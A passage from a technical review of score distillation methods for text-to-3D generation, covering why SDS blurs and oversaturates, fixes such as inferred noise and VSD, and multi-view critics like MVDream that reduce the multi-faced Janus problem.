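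$$\hat\epsilon_\phi - \epsilon = (1+\omega)\big[\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon_\phi(z_t; t)\big] + \big[\epsilon_\phi(z_t; t) - \epsilon\big]$$

The first bracket is the caption term, which makes the picture fit the text better. The second is the denoising term, which should keep the picture realistic. Since the weight multiplies only the caption term, raising it makes the denoising term matter less. Researchers disagree mainly about what is wrong with the denoising term.

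### A good picture does not survive the denoising term

Alldieck, Kolotouros and Sminchisescu (2024), in *Score Distillation Sampling with Learned Manifold Corrective*, rewrite the term using $\hat x_t$, the model's one-step guess at the clean picture behind the noise:

$$\epsilon_\phi(z_t; t) - \epsilon = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,\big(x - \hat x_t\big)$$

Each update moves the picture towards the guess, which is blurrier than the picture, especially at high noise. Training minimizes squared error, so the best guess is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. If the noise hides whether a strand of fur is light against dark or dark against light, even a perfect model would return grey, because that is the average of the two.

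A pixel's brightness might have a standard deviation of 1 across photographs and be 1 above average in this picture. At the noise level where picture and noise contribute equally to the variance, a perfect model's estimate, averaged over random noise, is then only 0.5 above average. The update moves the pixel down towards 0.5, which lowers the next estimate, and the pixel drifts to the average. Drawing more noise samples per step wouldn't help, because the mean update itself pulls the pixel towards the average.

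*VividDreamer* (2024) tests this pull by applying one SDS update with a step size of 1 to a high-quality image, which comes out oversmoothed. Real runs use steps about 100,000 times smaller, but the errors accumulate over thousands of steps. Alldieck and colleagues used SDS to edit existing images at a weight of 5, compared image statistics before and after, and found the same loss of fine detail.

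Alldieck and colleagues also trained a network with SDS to turn photographs of cats into bears, dogs, lions or squirrels. With a guidance weight of 15, the results had an average LPIPS (perceptual) distance of 0.401 from the original photographs, and CLIP matched them to the right caption 35.5% of the time. At a weight of 100, the distance fell to 0.201 and the accuracy rose to 48.2%. Stronger guidance changed the photographs less because the whole update was divided by the weight, so at 100 the denoising term had little influence and did less damage.

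Their repair keeps the diffusion model frozen and trains a small network on ordinary photographs to imitate the blur in the model's guesses at each noise level. The update then compares the guess with an equally blurred copy of the picture, so the blur cancels and any other correction remains. On the cat task, the repair gave a distance of 0.178 and an accuracy of 59.2% at a weight of 15. Starting from a plain grey canvas, it produced detailed pictures with balanced colours at a weight of 8.

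An early version of the small network made copies with too little contrast. The update kept "correcting" for the missing contrast, which oversaturated the pictures until the team normalized the copies. This shows that an error in the denoising term can cause oversaturation even without unusual guidance.

### Random noise and inferred noise

Lukoianov and colleagues trace the problem to the noise that SDS adds. They start from DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh randomness after its first step. At each step, DDIM predicts the noise in the current noisy picture, computes a clean guess, and puts the predicted noise back at a slightly lower level. Viewed as a series of updates to the clean guess, the same process adds noise to the guess, denoises it, and moves it by the difference. SDS follows these steps too, except that it draws new noise every time instead of deriving it from earlier predictions.

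For the two to agree, the added noise has to satisfy

$$\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_\phi\big(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon;\, y, t\big)$$

The added noise must be exactly the noise that the model would then predict. For the pixel that is 1 above average, the right noise value is also 1. The model's estimate of the pixel is then exactly 1 above average, so the pixel stays where it is. Only the move to a lower noise level changes the picture, so the update has no constant pull towards grey.

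On flat images, the program can save the noise from the previous step. With that change and a guidance weight of 7.5, the picture came out nearly as good as DDIM's, whereas SDS with the same critic and weight produced a blurry one. This success was almost guaranteed, because with saved noise the procedure is DDIM written in other variables. The experiment shows exactly what SDS lacks, but it doesn't provide independent evidence the way a surprising prediction would.

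In 3D there is no noise to save, because each step changes the object from a different camera. The program instead infers suitable noise by running the sampler backwards from the current render in up to ten steps. On 43 captions, a CLIP-based quality score rose from 76% for SDS to 82%, and the share of runs that crashed or produced an empty scene fell from 18.6% to 4.7%. Each object took 119 minutes instead of 66. On a sharpness score from the same family, SDS got 99% and the new method 98%, so the score did not reflect the blur that the method was built to remove. The pictures are better evidence. When Lukoianov and colleagues added their changes to SDS one at a time (a higher rendering resolution, then a steadily falling noise level, then the inferred noise), most of the visible improvement came with the last.

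Another experiment used random noise drawn once and kept for the whole run, to test whether the freshness of the noise matters or its content. The error in the equation above was the same as with fresh noise, which suggests that the noise has to match the picture and that keeping it fixed achieves little.

Keeping the noise fixed throughout a run can make results more varied across seeds. Alldieck and colleagues found that fixing the noise often made plain SDS unstable, but with their own update they could fix it in the caption term alone. When they repeated an image-editing experiment with ten seeds, the average LPIPS distance between one run and the others was 0.041 with fresh noise and 0.158 with fixed noise. Thousands of fresh draws apparently average away much of what distinguishes one seed from another, so some of the sameness of SDS results comes from the procedure and not from a lack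 of alternatives in the critic.

In another of Lukoianov's comparisons, the program inferred the noise without the caption but denoised with the caption at the ordinary weight of 7.5, and the 3D objects still came out oversaturated. Using the caption in both steps, with the sign of the guidance reversed when inferring the noise, removed the excess colour. Even at a weight far below 100, then, guidance towards the caption is enough to oversaturate the colours if the program repeats it at every step and nothing cancels it.

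### Variance, and an unwanted noise component

Katzir and colleagues emphasize the randomness of the updates more than their average. They treat the caption-free prediction as the sum of a correction towards realistic pictures and an estimate of the noise. SDS subtracts the true noise, but the estimate never matches it exactly, so the remainder pushes the picture in a random direction at each step. This remainder is noisiest at low noise levels, where fine details form, so details smear while the overall shape stays intact. On this view, a weight of 100 works because it overwhelms the remainder.

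Katzir and colleagues' method, noise-free score distillation, stops subtracting the true noise. At the lowest fifth of noise levels, it uses the caption-free prediction unchanged, assuming it contains little noise. At higher levels, it subtracts the prediction for a caption that lists faults, such as "unrealistic, blurry, low quality", which should cancel the noise estimate and leave the correction. In a test on flat images with 1,000 steps and the same noise for both methods, it produced more realistic fur and flames at a guidance scale of 7.5 than SDS did at 100. Katzir and colleagues compared selected pictures by eye and reported no scores.

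The systematic pull and the random smearing can both be real. The pull can't be the whole explanation, because VSD in theory has the same average update as SDS but gives sharp results at a guidance scale of 7.5. Nor does random smearing explain why the guess behind each update is itself blurred.

McAllister, Ge and colleagues tested several methods on a larger scale in *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions*. They took 5,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and optimized one picture for each with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the critic. They computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, with lower scores being better. DDIM scored 49.12, SDS with a weight of 100 scored 86.02, and noise-free score distillation with a weight of 7.5 scored 91.70.

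VSD's score of 59.22, against 91.70 for the method of Katzir and colleagues, counts against their argument that VSD removes the same noise component and just takes more computation. Their method may have scored worse because a list of faults is a poor stand-in for that component. The implementation may also differ from theirs. The formula that McAllister and colleagues print for the method subtracts the fault caption's prediction at low noise levels, whereas Katzir and colleagues subtract it at high ones. If the code has the same reversal, the 91.70 doesn't measure the published method. Alldieck and colleagues, using their own adaptation of the method, found that it damaged edited images less than SDS but also changed them less towards the caption.

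### Can guidance do the work alone?

One way to avoid the harm done by the denoising term is to delete it and keep only the caption term, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) do in *Text-to-3D with Classifier Score Distillation*. They noticed that during a normal 3D run, the part of the update that remains without guidance is several times larger than the unweighted caption term. Yet a run with no guidance fails altogether, while a run with a guidance weight of 40, where the caption term dominates, succeeds. They concluded that the caption term drives the optimization.

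CLIP matched 81.8% of their 3D objects to the right caption, against 73.1% of DreamFusion's, and people chose their results in 59.4% of 2,289 comparisons among several methods. But they also used captions describing unwanted qualities, a different image model from DreamFusion's, and a second stage at higher resolution, so the deletion can't explain all of the improvement.

The results are less favourable on flat images, where Yu and colleagues report that their method causes artifacts. Alldieck and colleagues independently tried the caption term alone and got unstable runs with unrealistic colours and noisy patterns. On the 5,000 captions, the caption term alone scored 89.96, slightly worse than SDS. A similar score is to be expected, because at a weight of 100 the caption term makes up nearly all of the SDS update. McAllister and colleagues got very similar pictures with and without the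 rest of the update.

In the earlier example of the fox's redness, the caption term pushes the picture towards red equally hard, however red it already is. Only the denoising term balances this push, so without it the redness grows indefinitely.

Yu and colleagues suspect that this works better in 3D because of the scene representation and the use of many views. Poole and colleagues' remark about bounded colours fits that guess, as does the natural smoothness of a NeRF, which Katzir and colleagues mention. A constraint in the renderer may provide some of the control that the denoising term was meant to provide. If so, Yu's and Alldieck's teams agree more than they appear to, since both sets of results would mean that the caption term is enough to make a recognisable object but something else has to limit it.

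### An experiment that separates two errors

McAllister and colleagues treat each update as an attempt to move the current picture from its own distribution (the source) to the distribution of good pictures that match the caption (the target). The ideal direction is the difference between two denoising paths, one towards each distribution. They identify two errors in SDS.

The first error is that SDS uses the wrong source. The current picture is a smooth, oversaturated image of the right subject, but at high guidance SDS subtracts the caption-free prediction, which treats the picture as a typical image of any subject. The second error is linear approximation, since SDS replaces each curved path with one straight step.

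The proposed remedy for the wrong source is to describe the source in words. The program runs SDS for 500 steps, then for the remaining 2,000 it subtracts the prediction for the same caption with words such as "oversaturated", "smooth" and "blurry" added. Five lists of faults that GPT-4 wrote worked about as well. This method takes no more time than SDS, whereas VSD estimates the source with a second model, which takes more computation.

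To avoid the linear approximation, the program follows the full path, running the sampler backwards from the current picture to noise and then forwards to the target. McAllister and colleagues tested both the linear approximation and the full path with each of the three source estimates, the most useful comparison in this literature. The numbers are FID scores, and the score to match is DDIM's 49.12.

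| Estimate of the source | One straight step | Full path |
|---|---|---|
| No caption, as in SDS | 86.02 | 63.31 |
| Caption plus a list of faults | 67.89 | 60.07 |
| Second model, as in VSD | 59.22 | 55.65 |

SDS is 36.9 points behind DDIM. Following the full path recovers 22.7 points, and the second model recovers 26.8. Using both recovers 30.4, far less than the sum of their separate gains, so the two remedies must partly fix the same problem.

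That overlap makes sense because the full path begins by running the sampler backwards, which replaces random noise with inferred noise, and this is Lukoianov's remedy. The right-hand column therefore changes both the noise and the number of steps. Alldieck and colleagues tested the number of steps separately. They added random noise as usual and then denoised in five steps, and the result was about as blurred as with SDS. More steps made no significant difference. Together, the two experiments suggest that the gain comes mainly from the inferred noise and less from following the curve. However, they used different critics and tasks, and nobody in this group of papers tested inferred noise with a single step on the 5,000 captions.

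The comparison has other limitations. Guidance weights differ between methods, from 7.5 for VSD to 100 for SDS, because the team used the setting that suited each. The full-path runs also began with a stage of single steps, since inversion from a poor starting picture tended to get stuck. In 3D, the full path usually added artifacts and made the optimization less stable. The textual remedy did work in 3D. In a test with 31 captions and 37 participants, people preferred its objects to those of SDS or VSD in 75.7% of comparisons.

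### What follows about the critic

Several teams kept the diffusion model frozen, changed only how the program used its predictions, and got sharper pictures with more natural colours. McAllister and colleagues compared SDS with their own update on two other critics, the larger image model SDXL and the multi-view model MVDream, and their update gave more natural colours with both. Because blur and oversaturation follow the update rule from critic to critic and largely go away when only the rule changes, a lack of knowledge in the critic doesn't explain them.

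The textual remedy works only if the frozen critic's predictions distinguish an oversaturated picture of a cottage from a normal one. So the critic already contained the information needed to correct the fault, but the SDS update didn't use it.

This doesn't show that the critic is reliable on every input. At high noise levels, the noise hides a picture's flaws, but at low levels the flaws remain visible and the critic receives an input unlike its training data. Lukoianov and colleagues suspect that its predictions are unreliable there, and that inferred noise helps partly by hiding the flaws. If so, a better update rule may succeed by keeping the critic on familiar inputs. The critic would still have this weakness, but its effect on the results would depend on the update rule. The best combination in the table also remains 6.5 points behind ordinary sampling, and there is no agreed explanation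 for that gap.

The problem with the update rule could still lie in either its objective or the search. Alldieck and colleagues observed that the defects of both the caption term and SDS became more pronounced with longer optimization. If the search had failed to reach a good solution, more steps should reduce the defects. We would expect them to worsen if the optimization were successfully approaching the wrong target, as the analysis of the SDS objective predicts.

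### Repeated faces need more than one view

These experiments don't settle the cause of the Janus problem, because a flat picture has a single view and can't contain a second face on the far side. A flat picture can still have duplicated parts, such as the two-tailed mouse that Alldieck and colleagues found in an SDS picture at high guidance. But a model given the whole mouse can in principle detect the extra tail, while a model given one side of a dog at a time has no access to the face on the other side.

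Correcting the colour doesn't remove the extra faces either. Katzir and colleagues say the Janus problem remains with their method, and Lukoianov and colleagues found it stronger with their method than with SDS. At a weight of 7.5, an image model's output tends not to reflect some words of the caption, which can include "back view". Lukoianov and colleagues saw the same problem in other methods that lower the weight, and had to add separate measures to counter it.

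Alldieck and colleagues report the opposite trend in their DreamFusion runs, where a higher guidance weight made repetition worse and an eagle grew a third wing and an extra claw. Both findings could be true if the caption's words about the camera have too little effect under weak guidance, while strong guidance exaggerates the features the caption most suggests. But the teams used different image models, and each relied on a handful of pictures without counting how many objects had repeated parts at each weight.

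## Counts of multi-faced objects, and what happens when the critic sees several views

Researchers have counted repeated parts in 3D objects, but not in flat images. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D*, Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues (2024) ran twelve methods on the same 100 captions from DreamFusion's list, with one object per caption, and inspected every object by hand. Half the captions describe animals, where repeated parts are more common.

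Reviewers also judged whether each object captured everything in its caption. Two automatic measures supplement these judgments: CLIP's accuracy in matching renders to captions, and FID (lower is better), measured against pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the same captions.

| Method | Critic | Janus problem | Fits caption, by hand | Fits caption, by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | One view | 69% | 63% | 55% | 117 |
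| DreamFusion with Perp-Neg | One view, with negative captions | 64% | 56% | 54% | 128 |
| Magic3D | One view | 69% | 51% | 52% | 130 |
| TextMesh | One view | 58% | 55% | 45% | 130 |
| ProlificDreamer | One view | 78% | 72% | 75% | 84 |
| DreamGaussian | One view | 87% | 15% | 31% | 192 |
| GSGEN | One view, plus a 3D model | 66% | 64% | 76% | 104 |
| GaussianDreamer | One view, 3D model for the starting shape | 46% | 74% | 71% | 93 |
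| DreamGaussian with MVDream | Several views | 8% | 51% | 22% | 159 |
| MVDream | Several views | 0% | 73% | 64% | 81 |
| Fei and colleagues, first stage | Several views | 1% | 76% | 57% | 94 |
| Fei and colleagues, both stages | Several views, then both kinds | 6% | 78% | 74% | 79 |

With a multi-view critic, 0% to 8% of the objects were multi-faced, compared with 46% to 87% without one. ProlificDreamer, which introduced VSD, produced multi-faced objects more often than DreamFusion, although its single views look better.

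The two DreamGaussian releases are the most informative pair in the table because they come closest to an experiment that changes only the critic, though they may differ in other settings. DreamGaussian stores an object as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a representation called Gaussian splatting. Its developers later released a version that uses the multi-view model MVDream as the critic, and the rate of multi-faced objects fell from 87% to 8%.

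GSGEN and GaussianDreamer try to supply 3D knowledge differently, by starting from a rough shape produced by an early generator trained on 3D objects. GSGEN also uses such a generator to constrain the optimization. Their counts of 66% and 46% suggest that a good starting shape offers limited protection when it is followed by thousands of optimization steps against a single-view critic.

### How far to trust the counts

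Fei and colleagues define the Janus problem broadly enough to include a corgi with three ears or an object with a missing part, so their figures cover much more than extra faces. Of the 50 animals and 50 other objects generated by DreamGaussian, 87 were faulty. At least 37 of the faulty ones were therefore not animals, and the captions for that group include "a ripe strawberry" and a stack of pancakes.

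Small differences in the table mean little. Perp-Neg's improvement from 69% to 64% amounts to five captions. Even if it repaired five objects and spoiled none, five coin tosses would all land the same way one time in sixteen. The rise from 1% to 6% in Fei's own method is equally weak evidence on its own. MVDream's zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The code differs between methods too. DreamFusion, Magic3D, TextMesh and ProlificDreamer had no public code, so Fei and colleagues used reconstructions from threestudio, an open-source library. The 69% was therefore measured on a reconstruction of DreamFusion, not on Google's own system. They ran the original code for the other methods, so the comparison of DreamFusion with and without Perp-Neg may also reflect differences between the two programs.

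They report no measure of agreement between raters, and they included their own method in the comparison. All of this could move a figure by several points, but it could hardly turn 8% into 87%.

### Putting the camera into the caption

To counter the critic's bias towards front views, DreamFusion adds words such as "back view" to the caption, but the image model often fails to respond to them. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (Armandpour, Sadeghian et al., 2023) tested Stable Diffusion on side and back views of a panda, a lion and a peacock, with 50 random seeds per caption. 42.0% of the side views and 14.6% of the back views were photorealistic and matched the request.

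With a negative caption, the program follows the direction for "a panda, back view" and subtracts the direction for "a panda, front view". Both captions include a panda, so the subtraction also removes much of the panda. In the same test, an existing method of this kind lowered the success rates to 12.7% for side views and 2.0% for back views.

Perp-Neg, the method that Armandpour and colleagues propose, subtracts only the part of the negative direction that the main caption doesn't share. Write $d_+$ for the difference that the main caption makes to the predicted noise, and $d_-$ for the difference that the negative caption makes. The program computes

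$$d_-^{\perp} = d_- - \frac{\langle d_-,\, d_+\rangle}{\|d_+\|^2}\; d_+$$

and follows $d_+ - w_-\,d_-^{\perp}$, where $w_-$ is the weight of the negative caption. Suppose there were only two directions, "panda" and "front", with $d_+ = (4, 0)$ and $d_- = (3, 2)$. At a weight of 1, plain subtraction leaves $(1, -2)$, so most of the panda is gone. Perp-Neg subtracts only $(0, 2)$ and leaves $(4, -2)$.

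With this change, Stable Diffusion produced the requested side view 73.1% of the time and the back view 40.4%. The critic's weights stayed the same, so they already encoded some information about what the back of a panda looks like, and simply naming the view had used little of it.

The improvement is large, but it may still be too small to make a correct object the best one. Take the three cameras around a dog again and use these success rates as the critic's probabilities. Assume that the front camera always gets a front view and that every failed picture shows the front. The average log probabilities are then:

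| What the front, side and back cameras see | Plain view words | Perp-Neg |
|---|---|---|
| Front, front, front | −0.23 | −0.61 |
| Front, side, front | −0.34 | −0.28 |
| Front, side, back | −0.93 | −0.41 |

The three-faced dog scores best with plain view words. Perp-Neg raises the correct dog above it, but a dog with a second face at the back scores higher than both. Some of the failed pictures were presumably side views or unrealistic, so the true odds are better than this. Even so, the arithmetic shows how a critic can respond to the camera much more reliably and still give a two-faced object the highest score.

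The 3D results are consistent with this. Armandpour and colleagues ran a public copy of DreamFusion on six captions with 14 seeds each, with and without Perp-Neg. Adding Perp-Neg increased the number of objects free of the Janus problem from 6 to 17 out of 84. The original 6 were all Lamborghinis or Super Marios. For the four animal captions, the number rose from 0 to 8 out of 56.

They had first tuned the negative weights for each caption on flat images, and the settings that gave more accurate views there also reduced repeated faces more in 3D. This is good evidence that failure to follow view words is part of the cause, but the 17 successes depended on that tuning. *Instant3D* (2023) calls the choice of weight critical and replaces the manual tuning with a formula that raises the weight when the problem is more severe. *EfficientDreamer* (2023), which uses a critic that judges views from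 four sides together, also tested Perp-Neg with DreamFusion and found that it only partly solved the problem.

*Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2023) limits the critic's corrections and removes misleading words from the prompt. Score debiasing clips the corrections at a threshold, which for Stable Diffusion rises steadily from 2.0 to 8.0 during a run. The limit is therefore strictest early on, when the object's overall shape is still forming. Prompt debiasing deletes words that rarely go with the requested view. For example, "smiling" in a caption for the back of a dog can lead to a face that shouldn't be there.

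Clipping limits how much damage a biased correction can do, and presumably limits useful corrections as well, but it gives the critic no new information. Deleting words removes a contradiction from the input, but the model may still draw a face when the caption says only "a dog, back view". Fei and colleagues did not include either technique in their count.

### Judging four views together

*MVDream* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a critic with perfect knowledge of the camera might not be enough to keep the views consistent. An eagle's body could be in the correct position in both the front and back views, while its head faces straight ahead in the first and to its right in the second. Each picture would suit its camera, but the two wouldn't show the same eagle.

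MVDream therefore predicts the noise in four pictures at once. Shi and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and extended its self-attention, which relates each part of a picture to the others, to all four pictures. They also gave the network the exact camera positions as numbers. They trained it on renders of 3D models from Objaverse, a public collection. About 30% of the time, they turned off the camera input and the links between pictures and trained on ordinary captioned images, so that the network would keep what it knew about subjects missing from the 3D data.

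To make an object, the program renders four views a quarter turn apart, adds noise, and applies SDS to all of them together. The caption no longer needs view words. For caption $y$, renders $x_1$ to $x_4$ and cameras $c_1$ to $c_4$, the quantity to maximize changes (leaving out the noise levels) as follows:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \log p(x_i \mid y, c_i) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \log p(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4 \mid y, c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4)$$

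The two expressions are equal only if the views are independent of one another, which views of one object never are.

MVDream could do better than Stable Diffusion because of its 3D training data, its exact camera positions or its judging several views together. Shi and colleagues tested this by training critics on one, two and four views with the same settings and camera input. The one-view critic still produced severe Janus problems. Two views reduced them greatly, and with four views they almost disappeared. The comparison uses pictures rather than counts, but it is the most useful evidence available on the cause, because the one-view critic failed despite having both the 3D data and the camera positions.

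Shi and colleagues blame its failure partly on imperfect camera labels. An object has no natural zero angle, as Fei and colleagues note, so two artists may build their dogs facing different ways. Suppose the dogs in a training set face four directions equally often. From any one camera, a one-view critic learns to assign a 25% probability to each of the front, back, left side and right side. Every combination of four views therefore gets the same score, including four front views.

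A four-view critic can learn that a front view at one camera goes with a back view at the opposite camera, without being given the direction the dog faces. A perfect critic would assign probability 1/4 to each of a correct dog's four orientations and zero to a dog with four faces. Giving the critic the camera position would be enough to rule out the four-faced dog if the labels were reliable and the dog held one pose. Judging the views together works without the labels and also rules out the mismatched eagle.

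MVDream keeps SDS's mode-seeking objective and needs no entropy term to prevent repetition, so mode-seeking alone doesn't produce repeated faces. When the critic scores four views together, the most probable set of pictures shows one coherent object.

MVDream changes two of the three candidate causes at once, the critic and the objective. The one-view experiment shows that a better-informed critic is not enough to prevent multi-faced objects when the objective still adds up separate scores.

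In *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation*, Lupaşcu, Stupariu and colleagues (2026) render two or more views at each step, use a frozen single-view critic to correct each one separately, and average the corrections. This makes the updates less erratic but doesn't change their average direction, so any incentive to repeat a face remains.

Using two opposite cameras per step raised CLIP accuracy on 43 captions from 74.8% to 83.8%, with the same total number of calls to the critic. Noisy updates had evidently been reducing quality. But on ten captions, MVDream scored better than a four-camera version on every measure of caption fit and image quality. Neither test included a hand count of repeated faces.

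### What the multi-view critic costs

Shi and colleagues report that MVDream's lighting and textures resemble those of the rendered 3D objects it was trained on, and that they had to add negative captions during optimization to keep the style of low-quality 3D models out of the results. MVDream also works at a lower resolution than the original Stable Diffusion, 256 × 256 pixels instead of 512 × 512.

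Adding ordinary images to the 3D training data helps a little. On 1,000 held-out objects, the FID of the generated pictures fell from 40.4 with 3D data alone to 39.0 with the mixture, and the pictures matched their captions slightly better. Captions that combine several things remain difficult. *Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model* (2024) attributes this to a weakness that MVDream inherits from Stable Diffusion, made worse because few 3D datasets contain whole scenes.

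Users nevertheless preferred MVDream when Shi and colleagues showed 38 of them videos of objects from five methods and asked for the best one. They chose MVDream in 78% of 914 answers, which covered 40 captions. Shi and colleagues also say its output is at least as varied as that of earlier methods, but Fei and colleagues found it limited in variety and lacking in realism.

Fei and colleagues tried to recover the realism by bringing back the single-view critic. Their method runs 2,000 steps with MVDream alone, then 1,000 steps with MVDream and Stable Diffusion together, giving Stable Diffusion half the weight. The second stage improved FID from 94 to 79 and CLIP accuracy from 57% to 74%. It also raised the Janus count from 1% to 6%.

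An increase of five objects could be chance, but two other observations support a real effect. Fei and colleagues varied the length of the second stage from 300 to 1,000 steps, and in the six examples they show, fine detail increased and repeated parts appeared as the number of steps grew. They also ran 1,000 extra steps with MVDream alone, which did not make the objects more realistic, so the gain in realism came from Stable Diffusion rather than longer optimization.

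Adding the two critics' updates amounts to optimizing a weighted sum of their log probabilities. A second face makes the object less probable under the multi-view critic but makes one view more probable under the single-view critic, so it appears when the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss. Starting from a coherent object makes this less likely, because the optimizer has to pass through half-formed faces that both critics rate as improbable, but the incentive to add a face is present at every step.

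The table suggests that consistency may reduce image quality less than this experiment implies. The original MVDream had no Janus problems and an FID of 81, close to the 79 of Fei's full method. Much of what Fei's second stage repaired may have been a weakness of the first stage, which used Gaussian splatting and a shorter run. However, MVDream took 1.83 hours of GPU time per object, compared with half an hour for Fei's full method, and its CLIP accuracy was ten points lower.

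### Automatic scores miss the repeated faces

Across the twelve methods in the table, CLIP accuracy has almost no correlation with the Janus count (about −0.03). GSGEN and ProlificDreamer have the highest CLIP accuracy, yet 66% and 78% of their objects were faulty. With the multi-view critic, DreamGaussian's Janus count fell by 79 points and the share of its objects that reviewers found faithful to the caption rose from 15% to 51%, even though its CLIP accuracy fell from 31% to 22%.

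Like the critics that produced the faults, CLIP scores one picture at a time. The FID here has an additional problem because its reference pictures come from Stable Diffusion, which seldom generates the back of an animal, so a correct back view can worsen an object's score. ProlificDreamer's FID of 84 is close to MVDream's 81.

Human reviewers also didn't reliably penalize repeated faces when asked how well an object captured its caption, since an object with a second head can still contain everything the caption mentions. They judged that 72% of ProlificDreamer's objects and 73% of MVDream's captured their captions well, although the Janus rates were 78% and 0%, respectively.

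The full results of the CLIP test in *DreamFusion* show how much a second critic of the same kind can reveal. Poole and colleagues used three CLIP networks, and Dream Fields had optimized against the middle one. Random guessing would score 0.7%.

| What CLIP had to match to a caption | CLIP B/32 | CLIP B/16 | CLIP L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1% | 79.1% | – |
| Dream Fields, colour | 78.6% | 99.9% | 82.9% |
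| Dream Fields, plain white | 1.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Stripped-down DreamFusion, colour | 81.5% | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| Full DreamFusion, colour | 75.1% | 77.5% | 79.7% |
| Full DreamFusion, plain white | 42.5% | 46.6% | 58.5% |

Dream Fields scored about 20 points lower on the networks it had not optimized against, which measures how far it had adapted to one network's peculiarities. The stripped-down DreamFusion can't have adapted to any of these networks, since it never optimized against CLIP. Yet all three score this version, which gave the bulldog several heads, higher than the full method. Scores for real photographs are available for two of the networks, and both score this version higher than the photographs too. A front view of a dog's face is very easy to match to a caption about a dog, so an object with faces on every side gets a high score from every side.

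A held-out critic can therefore reveal faults that depend on one network's errors, but not faults that all networks of its kind miss. Plain white renders revealed the missing shapes in Dream Fields, but they would be less useful for detecting a dog's well-sculpted second head, which still looks like a dog's head in white.

Fei and colleagues also tried to detect the Janus problem automatically. Their program rendered a video of each object from all sides and computed image features for every frame with CLIP or with DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. It then looked for frames from the far side that resembled the first frame. At best, it matched their own labels around 50% of the time. If they tested it on all twelve methods, always answering "no Janus problem" would have been right 54% of the time. They suspect that these features describe a picture as a whole and capture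 parts such as eyes and ears poorly. They also tried image-captioning models, but this failed because the captions did not describe the parts reliably.

Lupaşcu and colleagues use a similar measure, how closely CLIP's features for the front of an object match those for the back, where a lower score should mean less repetition. MVDream scored 0.914 and their own single-view method scored 0.890, which would make the single-view method more consistent. They call the result inconclusive because the measure only weakly separates good objects from bad ones. In another of their experiments MVDream scored 0.894, so the score can differ almost as much between two runs of the same model as it did between the two methods.

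### Generators trained on 3D data

By 2025, much of the field had stopped optimizing objects against image models. A shortage of 3D data had led to the technique, but as collections grew, developers could train generators on 3D objects directly. Objaverse-XL, the largest public 3D collection according to Li, holds tens of millions of objects, though with limited variety.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ITS3D*, describe the stages of this change. Methods that lift 2D supervision into 3D came first, followed by multi-view diffusion models and then by networks that reconstruct an object from a few generated views. Alongside these came diffusion models that generate a 3D representation. Their experiments use two models of this last kind, GaussianCube and TRELLIS.

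Cen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Image Conditioned 3D Generation*, call native 3D generators strong alternatives to methods that rely on image models, and say that this reliance often limits 3D consistency. TRELLIS, one such generator, works in two stages. In the first, a network starts from random noise in a compressed 3D grid and repeatedly predicts how the noise should change to become a plausible shape. In the second, another network does the same for the appearance of the occupied cells, and a decoder turns the result into a mesh or another usable form. The program follows a fixed schedule and then stops, without searching for the object that a critic rates highest.

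These generators depend on viewpoint in a different way, because many take a picture as input and must generate the sides it doesn't show. Cen and colleagues gave several of them either a clear front view or a low-angle view of the same toys and measured a Fréchet distance, which, like FID, is lower when the results resemble the real objects. The distance rose from 56 with the front view to 144 with the low-angle view for TRELLIS, and from 47 to 126 for UniLat3D, a later one-stage model. Averaging the predictions of an image-based and a text-based model at each step lowered the low-angle distance to 82.

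This progress can't all be credited to sampling instead of optimizing, because the new generators changed the training data as well as the procedure. MVDream had already brought the Janus count to zero in Fei's test while still optimizing each object with SDS.

Optimization against critics also continues. Zhou and colleagues search for starting noise that leads a 3D generator to objects with high scores from HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. At first, their iterative searches made the objects worse with each round. They traced this to the noise drifting away from the standard Gaussian distribution that the generator is designed for. Resetting the noise's mean and spread before each generation solved the problem, and the iterative searches then did better than drawing noise at random.

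Score distillation is still used where 3D training data are missing. *Dream-in-Style* (Kompanowski and Hua, 2024) uses it to make 3D objects in the style of a reference picture, such as a car made of fire. Kompanowski and Hua found that models that convert one picture into a 3D object handle effects like flames around a car poorly, and that methods that restyle a finished object usually don't change its shape. With score distillation, the shape and the style can develop together. Lupaşcu and colleagues also still build on a frozen image model, because it requires no 3D training data and accepts captions on almost any subject.

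## Experiments that add a model of the optimizer's own output

Multi-view critics reduce repeated faces by changing the critic's input. Other methods keep a single-view critic and add a second network trained to model the optimizer's current output. The best known is variational score distillation (VSD), from *ProlificDreamer* (2023).

### How variational score distillation works

The second network starts as a copy of the frozen diffusion model. The program keeps the copied weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, a low-compute form of fine-tuning called LoRA. It then alternates between two steps.

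1. Update the object. The program renders it from a camera $c$, adds noise, and runs both models on the noisy render. It subtracts the second model's noise prediction from the frozen model's guided prediction and pushes the difference back through the renderer.
2. Update the second model. The program trains it to predict the noise in a noisy render, given the caption and the camera position.

With $\epsilon_\psi$ for the second model, the object's average update is

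$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon,c}\left[\,w(t)\,\big(\hat\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon_\psi(z_t; y, t, c)\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

SDS uses the raw noise $\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\psi$. The critic's prediction and $\epsilon_\psi$ are both rescaled scores, the first for the critic's images and the second for the current renders. When the two distributions match, the scores cancel and the object stops changing.

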